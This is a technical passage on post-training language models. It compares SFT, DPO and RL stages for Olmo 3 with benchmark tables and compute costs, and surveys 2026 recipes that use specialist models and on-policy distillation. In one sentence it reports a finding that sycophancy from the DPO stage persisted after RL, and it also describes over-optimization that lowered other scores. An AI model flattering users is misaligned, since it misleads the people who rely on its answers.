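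*Olmo 3* compares four versions of the 7-billion-parameter model to see what each stage contributes. The versions that include RL get 1,000 steps of it.

| Stages | Average of 10 benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

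DPO alone added 2.6 points, RL alone 1.8, and the two together 4.0. The gains overlap only a little, which is a good reason to run both. Evaluation noise in the average score should be about 0.2 points, based on the variation the developers measured on each benchmark. But each setup was trained only once, so random variation in training could still account for some of the differences.

Part of the explanation may be that DPO makes the model more likely to succeed at least once in several attempts. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the DPO model did better than the SFT model even when each had 32 tries. Occasional successes matter for RL because GRPO gets a signal only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. With eight responses per group, about 8% of groups meet that condition for a problem the model solves 1% of the time, and 34% do for a problem it solves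 5% of the time.

The DPO model's advantage didn't last on every task. RL brought the SFT and DPO models to about the same level on Omega, a mathematics benchmark that the RL data targeted directly. On AIME 2025, the SFT model nearly caught up. On AlpacaEval, which RL didn't improve, the DPO model kept its lead.

Individual scores can fall from one stage to the next. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which its developers first released after 750 steps of RL and then trained further, to 2,300 steps.

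| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO made the model worse at following checkable instructions (IFEval and IFBench), but RL then made it better at them than it had been before DPO. RL also erased all of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval. RL doesn't reverse all of DPO's harms, though. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy from the DPO stage remained after the later RL.

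DPO cost far less than RL. A learning-rate sweep for the 32-billion-parameter model took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job, or at most about 1,200 GPU-hours for each learning rate. The additional RL alone took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. At the developers' price of $2 per GPU-hour, each DPO learning rate cost at most roughly $2,300, and the additional RL cost roughly $226,000. Most of the RL hardware was used to generate responses, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

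The DPO checkpoint with the highest scores may not be the best starting point for RL. For the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers limited the length difference between preferred and rejected chat responses to 100 tokens. This lowered the DPO model's math scores but made RL steadier and the final model better. They think the 7-billion-parameter model's shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit during RL. They ran RL from two DPO candidates and compared the final models, which takes a lot of compute but directly tests which candidate is the better starting point.

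Over-optimization also occurred in the RL stage. Training only on checkable instructions raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores. Training on the full mixture kept both high, although the reward in each area rose less than with training on that area alone.

### Recipes without a DPO stage

The largest open models of 2026 mostly use other post-training recipes. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast with written notes, summarizes several of them. Lambert and Timbers both worked on Olmo 3, and Timbers had read many of the labs' recent technical reports. Lambert made the slides behind the notes with AI assistance, so the table is a guide to the main stages, not a full account of any recipe.

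| Model | Released in 2026 | Main stages |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo Flash v2 | January | SFT, about six specialist models, distillation into one |
| Kimi K2.5 | January | SFT on text, joint RL on text and images |
| GLM-5 | February | SFT, then RL for reasoning, agent tasks and general use |
| DeepSeek V4 | April | More than ten specialist models, distillation into one |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June | SFT, two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists |
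| MAI-Thinking-1 | June | Three specialist RL runs, SFT on their outputs, a final RL run |

None of these outlines includes DPO. Timbers says it disappeared from leading recipes when DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made large-scale RL the central stage. Preferences are still used, but through a reward model during RL. Timbers names Olmo 3 as an exception.

The distillation in three of these recipes is on-policy. The developers first train a specialist, or teacher, for each area, usually with SFT and RL. The final model, the student, then writes its own responses, and training minimizes

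$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where the teacher is the specialist for that prompt. This is the KL divergence from the derivation of DPO, with the teacher in place of the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Nobody can compute the probabilities of $\pi^*$ in practice, but a teacher's take one forward pass.

The method keeps the main benefit of online training because the student learns from its own current responses. It also gives much more feedback than a preference label, which records only which of two responses is better. The teacher supplies a probability for every token, so a 500-token response yields 500 comparisons. However, the method requires training the teachers first.

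Interconnects gives three reasons for the spread of this method. RL has become expensive, and running it on mathematics, code and agent tasks together eventually improves some skills while weakening others. Specialists are cheap to make, and separate teams can build them in parallel. On-policy distillation has also matured. Mainly large organizations benefit from parallel teams. Lambert says that Olmo 3 was already close to the limits of what its nonprofit developer could organize, and that adding reasoning to the existing SFT, DPO and RL recipe was simpler but left less room for improvement. For models of about 7 to 30 billion parameters, Lambert is not sure that an RL-first recipe like DeepSeek's is useful at all.
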